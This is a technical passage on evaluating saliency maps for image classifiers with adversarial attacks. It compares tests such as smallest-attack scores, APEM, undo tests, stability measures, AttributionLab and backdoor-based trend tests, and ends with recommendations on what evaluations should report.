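The first factor is the size of the smallest attack on the whole image. It measures the robustness of the classifier's prediction and does not depend on the map. Dividing by it, as suggested earlier for Hsieh and colleagues' inside score, leaves the second factor, which is 1 divided by the share of the total gradient inside the mask.

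The second factor still depends on the network. Suppose an image has 1,000 values and each mask covers 50 of them. Network N has gradients of equal size everywhere, so every mask contains 5 per cent of the total and scores 20, and the test can't separate a good map from a random one. In network R, 50 values hold half of the total. A mask that covers exactly those 50 scores 2, while a random one scores about 20. The best map of N therefore gets ten times the score of the best map of R, although neither could be improved.

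### Why adversarial training gives sparser maps

Networks like R are not just hypothetical, because adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks pushes a network in that direction. Such training minimises the loss on the worst perturbation within the budget. For small ε, the loss at x + δ is approximately

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

where gᵢ now stands for the gradient of the loss. The worst perturbation is the one that FGSM uses, δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ). Each term then equals ε|gᵢ|, and the training minimises

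L(x) + ε Σ |gᵢ|

Adversarial training therefore adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute gradients. For ℓ2 attacks, the same argument gives a penalty of ε√(Σ gᵢ²), which is ε times the Euclidean length of the gradient.

A penalty on the sum of absolute gradients tends to set many of them to zero. Consider a linear classifier with two pixels, where the gradients are the weights. Suppose the first pixel differs by 1 between two classes and the second by 0.8, and the weights must separate the class scores by 1, so that w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1. Minimizing the sum of absolute weights gives (1, 0), which ignores the second pixel because the first gives more separation per unit of weight. Minimizing the Euclidean length instead spreads the weight across both pixels, giving (0.61, 0.49).

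Lunk, Garreau and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and two classes in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026). They let the amount of data and the width of the network grow while ε shrinks towards zero. In the limit, training selects a classifier that, among all those with the lowest possible loss, minimises the average sum of absolute gradients plus a measure of the network's complexity.

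They also measured gradients in larger networks, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Adversarial training lowered the average sum and raised the share of entries below a fixed threshold. Shrinking every gradient equally would also push more entries below the threshold, so the second result alone would be weak evidence. But Hoyer sparsity, which ignores overall scale, rose too. It did not rise after training against ℓ2 attacks or with stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights), as the derivation predicts.

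Lunk and colleagues note that their proof covers only a close variant of adversarial training, in which weight decay is about as strong as the adversarial penalty, and that it does not extend to deep networks or to maps such as integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. The experiments suggest that the effect on plain gradient maps extends beyond the cases the proof covers.

The sparser maps also tend to follow shapes that people recognise. Ilyas and colleagues show that, in a simplified model with two classes, adversarial training can bring the gradient closer to the direct line between the class averages. Mangla and colleagues similarly saw that, during adversarial training of a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, the perturbations gradually moved towards the parts of the image that distinguish the classes.

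Gradient maps look cleaner after adversarial training because the classifier has changed, while the formula for the map has stayed the same. A clean map of the adversarially trained classifier therefore doesn't show that the speckled map of the original classifier was wrong.

### Tests of a map's stability

Some tests instead use small perturbations to check whether similar images get similar saliency maps. In a paper from December 2025, Kiourti and colleagues argue that these tests conflate the stability of the map with the robustness of the classifier. The tests count two images as similar if their pixel values are close, but the classifier may treat them differently. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, the classifier mislabelled about half of the copies with random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel value, and 85 per cent of those with noise of up to 0.06. If the predicted label changes, a faithful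 map may have to change too.

A standard stability measure ranked integrated gradients last on a well-trained CIFAR-10 network and fourth on a poorly trained one. On chest X-rays, guided backpropagation fell from third place to last. An alternative measure counts an image as similar only if it is close to the original and has nearly the same score for the predicted class. It uses a generative network trained to produce such images and averages the distance between their saliency maps and the original's. It ranked the methods in the same order on well-trained and poorly trained networks.

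The criticism is sound, but the replacement still depends partly on the classifier. It allows the class score to differ by a fixed amount, 5 in Kiourti and colleagues' examples, which is a smaller relative difference for a network with larger scores. It also ignores the scores of the other classes, so two "similar" images can have very different margins. Stable maps also aren't necessarily faithful. A map that never changed would be perfectly stable, and in Kiourti and colleagues' comparison SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but the least faithful when they measured faithfulness by removing pixels.

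Stability also varies between networks that differ only in how they were trained. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, found that a sufficiently high learning rate (the size of the steps in training) made gradient maps more stable, but the benefit often did not extend to maps drawn from transformers' attention weights. They note that earlier work has largely not reported how much such choices matter.

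### Which comparisons between classifiers are unsafe

Neither the inside score nor the number of flips at a fixed ε is comparable between networks, because both also depend on how easy each network is to attack. Dividing the inside score by the size of the smallest attack on the whole image corrects for overall robustness but not for how the gradient is spread, so it is still unsafe to compare an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one. It is also unsafe to compare stability scores from networks with different training settings, and cleaner-looking maps of a robust network do not by themselves show that the saliency method has improved.

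Comparing two maps of the same network, with the same images, mask size and attack, avoids these problems. To compare results across networks, a tester can measure a random mask and the best mask found by a search on each network, then report where the map falls between them. In the example with 1,000 values, this would show that no map could do well or badly on network N. The search may miss the best possible mask, so a map may occasionally beat the one it finds.

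## Why the tests rank saliency methods differently

The attack-based tests rank saliency methods differently. SmoothGrad comes first when a tester undoes an attack pixel by pixel, and last in APEM, which scales an attack by the map. The plain gradient does well in both of those tests and in the search for the smallest attack, but comes last when a tester confines an attack to one region and checks whether the map highlights that region.

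### The rankings side by side

The table ranks each method among the saliency methods in the same comparison, leaving out controls such as random noise. The smallest-attack columns use the inside scores on ImageNet, and the APEM column uses the medians on VGG-16. A dash means the comparison did not include the method. The occlusion row combines leave-one-out, which removes single pixels, with occlusion of larger patches.

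| Map | Smallest attack, Hsieh and colleagues (of 8) | Smallest attack, Fel and colleagues (of 11) | APEM, Valle and colleagues (of 6) | Undo test, Nieradzik and colleagues (of 14) | Known region, Göpfert and colleagues (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | – | 6 | 6 | 1 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 7 | – | 7 | – |
| Guided backpropagation | – | – | 2 | – | 2 |
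| Grad-CAM | – | 9 | 5 | 8 | – |
| Occlusion | 6 | 11 | – | – | – |
| LIME | – | – | – | – | 1 |

The tests agree more than the extreme cases suggest. Of the nine pairs of methods that appear together in at least two columns of the table, six are always in the same order. For example, the plain gradient always ranks above integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and occlusion. The order changes for the other three pairs: the gradient and SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, and the gradient and guided backpropagation.

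One of these reversals depends on using the median. With the mean, SmoothGrad scores 44.4 in APEM and Grad-CAM 42.3, which moves SmoothGrad from sixth place to fourth. LIME ranked first in a test that included only two other methods, so its rank is little evidence of how it compares with the rest.

Some of the ranks depend on small differences in score. In Fel and colleagues' ImageNet results, the scores from second place to eleventh range only from 0.758 to 0.821. The same test separates the maps much more clearly on CIFAR-10, where integrated gradients scores almost six times as high as the plain gradient (0.154 against 0.026, where lower is better).

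### Shared gradients

The plain gradient may do well because the attacks and the map use the same gradient. In a linear classifier, undoing an FGSM change to a pixel with weight wᵢ restores ε|wᵢ| of the margin, so no map can order the pixels better than the plain gradient does.

In a deep network, the gradient changes as pixel values change. The effect of restoring a pixel depends on the gradient summed along the path from its attacked value to its original one, so the linear argument holds only to the extent that the gradient stays constant. It seems to hold quite well at a budget of 1/255, since the class probability hardly ever falls as the tester undoes the attack. It should not hold for full changes of colour, because gradients were almost useless for ranking unchanged pixels in the 2026 measurements on ImageNet networks. The gradient map's advantage should therefore shrink as the budget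 grows.

SmoothGrad came first in the undo test, which suggests that the linear account is incomplete, because in a linear classifier SmoothGrad would produce the same map as the plain gradient and tie with it. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image may give a better estimate of the gradient between the attacked image and the original. But it didn't help in the search for the smallest attack. Fel and colleagues gave SmoothGrad a score of 0.048 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.026 for the plain gradient, and 0.809 on ImageNet, compared with 0.769. On handwritten digits the scores were nearly equal, at 0.070 and 0.071. Shared gradients can explain why the plain gradient does well in three tests, but not why SmoothGrad's rank varies so much.

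#### Whether a black-box attack would remove the bias

Replacing a gradient-based attack with a black-box attack, which never computes a gradient, would change little for a linear classifier. The most damaging ℓ∞ perturbation is the same however the attacker finds it, so a perfect black-box attack would arrive at the FGSM perturbation.

An imperfect one would still favour the gradient map. Suppose the attack moves each pixel in the damaging direction with probability q and in the opposite direction otherwise. Undoing the change to pixel i then recovers, on average,

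(2q − 1) ε |wᵢ|

With q = 0.8, this is 0.6ε|wᵢ|. The attack's mistakes make the recovery smaller and noisier, but the gradient map's order is still the best as long as the attack is right more than half the time and its mistakes don't depend on the size of the weights.

An attack that moves whole patches could introduce a different bias. If one patch has two pixels with weights 4 and −4, and another has two pixels with weights 2 and 2, FGSM lowers the margin by 8ε through the first patch and by 4ε through the second. A black-box attack that moves both pixels of a patch in the same direction, as an attack made of uniform squares does, lowers the margin only through the second patch, because the effects in the first cancel. A test based on this attack would therefore favour a map that sums signed effects over regions.

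The bias towards the gradient map thus comes mainly from making small changes to a nearly linear function. A black-box attack also makes small changes, so it should have much the same bias. Running one on deep networks would still be worthwhile, because it could show whether misleading gradients had affected the ranking, which comparing FGSM with PGD can't show.

### Fine maps and coarse regions

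The plain gradient scores single pixels, while LIME scores whole patches. Because of this difference, two tests can rank a fine map and a coarse map in opposite orders. For example, the four-pixel classifier has weights 4, −2, 1 and 1. Suppose the first and third pixels form one patch and the second and fourth form another. If each map marks two pixels, the fine map picks the first and second, but the coarse map picks the first and third because it must mark a whole patch.

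In the undo test with ε = 0.1, restoring the fine map's two pixels recovers 0.6 of the lost margin and restoring the coarse map's two recovers 0.5, so the fine map scores higher. A localization test instead confines the attack to the first patch and measures how well each map's pixels overlap with it. The coarse map marks exactly the pixels in the patch, so its Jaccard index is 1. The fine map marks one of the patch's two pixels and one pixel outside it, so the overlap is one pixel out of three and the index is 0.33.

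Kuturin and colleagues measured both kinds of score on the same 200 locally edited photographs. Blurring the pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest changed the detector's output clearly more than blurring random ones. But SmoothGrad located the edits barely better than chance, with an average precision of 0.197 compared with 0.170 for a random map. Integrated gradients showed the same pattern, while the blob in the centre of the picture showed the opposite pattern. Locating an edited region and finding influential pixels are therefore separate abilities, even on the same images.

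The plain gradient probably came last in the known-region test in large part because of granularity. Hoedt and colleagues' results also suggest this, since LIME's lead over gradient maps nearly disappeared when they used equal squares.

A map's resolution explains less of the ranking on the undo test. The top two maps are fine, but the next four are coarse: Grad-CAM++, ReciproCAM, LayerCAM and ScoreCAM. All four beat integrated gradients and its blurred and guided variants, which score individual pixels. ReciproCAM and ScoreCAM do this without using gradients. To do well on this test, a fine map must also rank pixels in the right order.

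### Processing and contrast

Valle and colleagues capped the highest scores and multiplied the maps by brightness before running APEM. If this processing had caused SmoothGrad to rank last, SmoothGrad should have ranked higher without it.

SmoothGrad did hardly any better with separate scores for the three colours. Its median was 41, level with Grad-CAM at the bottom, while the plain gradient's was 137. SmoothGrad was already far behind before the processing increased the ratio of the gradient's median to SmoothGrad's from 3.3 to 5.1.

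Multiplying by the image also worsened the gradient's score in Fel and colleagues' smallest-attack test, where lower is better. The score rose from 0.026 to 0.095 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.769 to 0.814 on ImageNet. Integrated gradients with a black reference image includes the same factor and scored 0.813 on ImageNet, almost the same as the gradient multiplied by the image. The factor may therefore account for most of the gap between integrated gradients and the plain gradient on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, integrated gradients scored 0.154, worse than the gradient multiplied by the image, so something else must have contributed.

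Contrast is a more likely explanation for SmoothGrad's fall, because APEM uses the values of the scores while the undo test uses only their order. In the four-pixel example, the gradient map (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25) has an APEM gap of 0.262. The flatter map (1, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7) ranks the pixels identically, so the undo test gives both maps the same score. But an attack scaled by the flatter map puts a larger share of its strength into weak pixels. It needs a strength of 0.274 to reach the decision boundary, compared with 0.218 for the gradient map, and the gap falls from 0.262 to 0.206.

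A side result from Valle and colleagues fits this explanation. They found that SmoothGrad's maps were often less focused than those of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). SmoothGrad's mean gap was about 22 points lower than LRP's, even though an attack scaled by the inverted map needed more strength for SmoothGrad on average, which should have raised its gap. An attack scaled by SmoothGrad's own map must therefore have needed at least 22 points more strength on average than one scaled by LRP's. A diffuse map would have this effect, but so would a map with the wrong order. To tell which was responsible, a tester could replace every score with its rank and run APEM again.

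The two tests may also have used different versions of SmoothGrad. For APEM, Valle and colleagues averaged the maps from 100 noisy copies of each image, with a noise level of 0.2. Nieradzik and colleagues compared noise levels of 0.01, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 on one image, and 0.01 scored best on the undo test. If both groups measured noise on the same scale, Valle and colleagues used a noise level well above the one that scored best on the undo test.

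### The strength and norm of the attack

In a linear classifier, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks give the same ranking of single pixels, because restoring pixel i, which has weight wᵢ, recovers an amount of the lost score proportional to |wᵢ| after the best ℓ∞ attack and to wᵢ² after the best ℓ2 attack.

Different norms can rank regions differently. Suppose one region has weights 3, 0, 0 and 0, another has weights 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the margin is 0.6. The table gives the smallest attack within each region that reaches the decision boundary.

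| Region | Smallest ℓ∞ attack | Smallest ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The second region looks more important in ℓ∞ and the first in ℓ2. The ranks of coarse maps could therefore change with the norm even when the ranks of single pixels do not. No comparison in the table of rankings tests the same maps in two norms with everything else unchanged, so the size of this effect is unknown.

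The strength of the attack doesn't explain SmoothGrad's ranks very well. The undo test changes each value by one level, while APEM keeps increasing the attack until the prediction flips. SmoothGrad averages gradients over nearby images, so it should describe the network over a longer distance than a gradient at one point does, and stronger attacks should favour it. It did beat the plain gradient on the parachute photograph, where the gradient was strong only locally, but over thousands of images it did worse in APEM.

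### Checking the tests on a network with known pixels

These explanations don't establish which test ranks the methods correctly. A tester can check that only with a network for which the relevant pixels are known independently of any saliency map.

*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that designing the images does not guarantee that a network will use the intended pixels. In its images, objects at the centre and at the edge were both meant to matter, but a network trained on them reached 100 per cent accuracy while ignoring the objects at the centre. A map that marked only the objects at the edge would have been faithful to this network but half wrong when compared with the intended pixels.

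They therefore set the weights of a 17-layer network by hand. The network counts the pixels of each of several colours in an image and predicts the most common colour. Every pixel in the coloured patches affects the output equally, and the background has no effect. A second version imitates the unpredictable behaviour of trained networks on unfamiliar images. Any colour the network wasn't designed for activates extra channels, which feed into the count through random connections.

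Zhang and colleagues then ranked saliency methods in two ways, by how well their maps matched the known pixels and by their scores in three tests that replace pixels. The tests were insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N, which checks whether the saliency scores of a set of pixels add up to the change in output when those pixels are removed. The table gives the rank correlation between each test and the match with the known pixels.

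| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable on unfamiliar colours | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Ignores unfamiliar colours | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

Unfamiliar colours made every test less accurate and left the insertion test's ranking unrelated to the truth. This supports the main reason for using small attacks, which is to avoid distribution shift. But the insertion test reached only 0.42 even when unfamiliar colours had no effect, so a test, including one based on attacks, can avoid distribution shift and still be inaccurate.

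The study did not include an attack-based test, and its network would be a poor place to run one. The part that recognises a colour computes

C = ReLU(I_R + I_G + I_B − 2)

Each I is 1 if the pixel's red, green or blue value is exactly right, and 0 otherwise. Changing a single value by 1/255 therefore lowers C from 1 to 0, and the pixel is no longer counted. In the unpredictable version, the change also activates the extra channels. The smallest possible attack would have the same effect as a complete change of colour. A fair check would need a hand-built network that tolerates small changes, as trained networks do in most directions.

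*AttributionLab* also shows how much a method's settings can affect its score. Zhang and colleagues scored maps by combining the share of the map on relevant pixels with the share of relevant pixels covered, and set a pass mark of 0.5. LIME failed when one standard segmentation program divided the image, passed with another, and passed a stricter mark of 0.6 with a third. Integrated gradients and occlusion failed with black as the reference colour and passed with the true background colour, a very dark grey. A method may likewise rank low in an attack-based test mainly because its settings were poorly chosen.

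Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, used trained networks instead. They pasted geometric shapes onto busy illustrations and drew the backgrounds for every class from the same source, so that only the shape could predict the label. Their networks reached about 99 per cent accuracy. These networks are more realistic than a hand-built one, but it is less certain which pixels they use, because a network could recognise a square by its corners alone.

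### Trend-based tests

In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, He, Chen and colleagues (2023) were concerned that removal tests often rank random selection first. In one example, removing the top fifth of a program's words, as ranked by a gradient map, lowered a security classifier's confidence by 72.33 per cent, while removing a random fifth lowered it by 88.13 per cent.

Their tests don't remove anything from the input. They change the network or the input gradually and check whether the map changes in step. One of them works as follows:

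1. Start with an ordinary trained network and train it further on images with a backdoor trigger for a chosen class.
2. Save a copy of the network at regular intervals.
3. Show every copy the same image with the trigger, and record the probability of the chosen class.
4. Make a saliency map for each copy, and record what share of the trigger its top pixels cover.
5. Compute the correlation between the two series.

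In an example with ResNet-18, the trend test gave a correlation of 0.979 for the plain gradient and 0.607 for LIME, which reverses their order in the known-region test. Both tests use a region that the tester chose, but they score maps differently. The trend test measures whether a map responds to a change in the network, while the Jaccard index measures how completely the map outlines a region. If a map's coverage of the trigger rises from 0 to 10 per cent exactly in step with the probability, the correlation is 1, even though the map misses nine-tenths of the trigger. A map that always marks the trigger's corner gets no credit in the trend test because its coverage is constant.

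He and colleagues report that every method did poorly on traditional tests with complex data, while some, including integrated gradients, did well on the trend tests. Their triggers come from training, so the results don't directly settle which attack-based test is right. The same idea would also work with an attack confined to one region. A tester could strengthen the attack in small steps and check whether the map's score inside that region rises as the margin falls.

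### Controls that ignore the classifier

Random noise is the usual control, but it doesn't expose every weakness. Domeniconi and colleagues tried a map with a score of 0.5 at every pixel except for one 0 and one 1. This useless map did about as well as real ones on Average Drop, a common measure that multiplies the image by the map and records the classifier's loss of confidence.

They also tried a map of all 1s with a single 0, which exposes a problem in APEM. If the 0 is on the fourth pixel in the four-pixel example, an attack scaled by the map reaches the boundary at a strength of 0.257. The inverted map puts the whole attack on the fourth pixel, which needs a strength of 0.6. The gap is 0.343, higher than the gradient map's 0.262. If the 0 falls on a random pixel, the average gap is still about 0.10, whereas a useless map should average zero.

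The effect would be larger in a photograph, where the inverted map would put the whole attack on one pixel out of tens of thousands. Changing that pixel to any valid colour would usually not flip the label, so ε⁺ would have no finite value. Valle and colleagues included no control maps that could have revealed this.

A control's result can also depend on the type of image. Kuturin and colleagues found that deleting the centre of the picture had less effect than deleting random pixels on fully AI-generated photographs, but not on edited ones. They accept a map only if it reliably beats the best control. Eight maps passed on the generated photographs and twelve on the edited ones, though Kuturin and colleagues caution that passing doesn't prove a map faithful. On an earlier detector, replacing deleted regions with an average colour instead of a blur turned one family of maps' advantage into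 a disadvantage.

### What an evaluation should report

An evaluation should report the attack, its loss function, the number of steps and restarts, and the software used. It should also repeat at least part of the comparison using an attack that works differently.

An evaluation should state the norm, size and scale of its perturbation budget, and measure the size on the final image after rounding. Results at several sizes are more useful than results at one, because they show where the gradient map's advantage begins to shrink. For a minimum-norm attack, the evaluation should report the typical size of the perturbations the attack found.

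A paper that tests saliency maps with attacks should report what share of the images changed label and how it scored the others. The scoring can change the results a lot. The detector that Kuturin and colleagues selected recognised only 75 of 200 edited photographs as altered. When they scored every photograph it missed as zero, the best map's precision in locating the edits fell from 0.466 to 0.200. A tester who excludes failed attacks should also report the results with them included.

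Mask area can also change which method scores best. On breast MRI scans, Poolpol and colleagues found that Grad-CAM and a method based on attention weights tied for the best deletion score over the whole image. Over the first 30 per cent of the removals, the attention method had the better (lower) score, 0.110 compared with 0.117 for Grad-CAM. Researchers should therefore report the full curve, or at least the scores at a few fixed areas, and state whether they measure area in pixels or colour values.

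The report should also state how the maps were prepared, including the noise level, reference image, segmentation program, treatment of negative scores and any clipping or multiplication. It should also state which output each map explains. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all the classes, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 of a random order. If one method's map is for a single class and another's is for no particular class, the first method can look better only because it had more information about the prediction.

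Every test needs a random map, a central blob and an edge map as controls, plus some nearly constant maps if it uses the values of the scores. It should also give an interval for each map's advantage over the best control, computed from independent images. Kuturin and colleagues had 368 edits of only 217 scenes, and treating each scene as one observation widened their intervals by 5 to 64 per cent. Göpfert and colleagues averaged ranks over 12,160 maps per method, but these all came from 112 photographs, so their effective sample is much smaller than 12,160.

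The evaluation should run the same maps through more than one kind of test, including at least one that doesn't rely on small gradient steps. It should leave the control maps out when reporting agreement between tests, because saliency methods easily outscore noise and this inflates the agreement. It should also list the pairs of methods whose order changes. If SmoothGrad beats the plain gradient in one test and loses in another, the evaluation should report both scores and the conditions that produced them, since an average rank would hide these.
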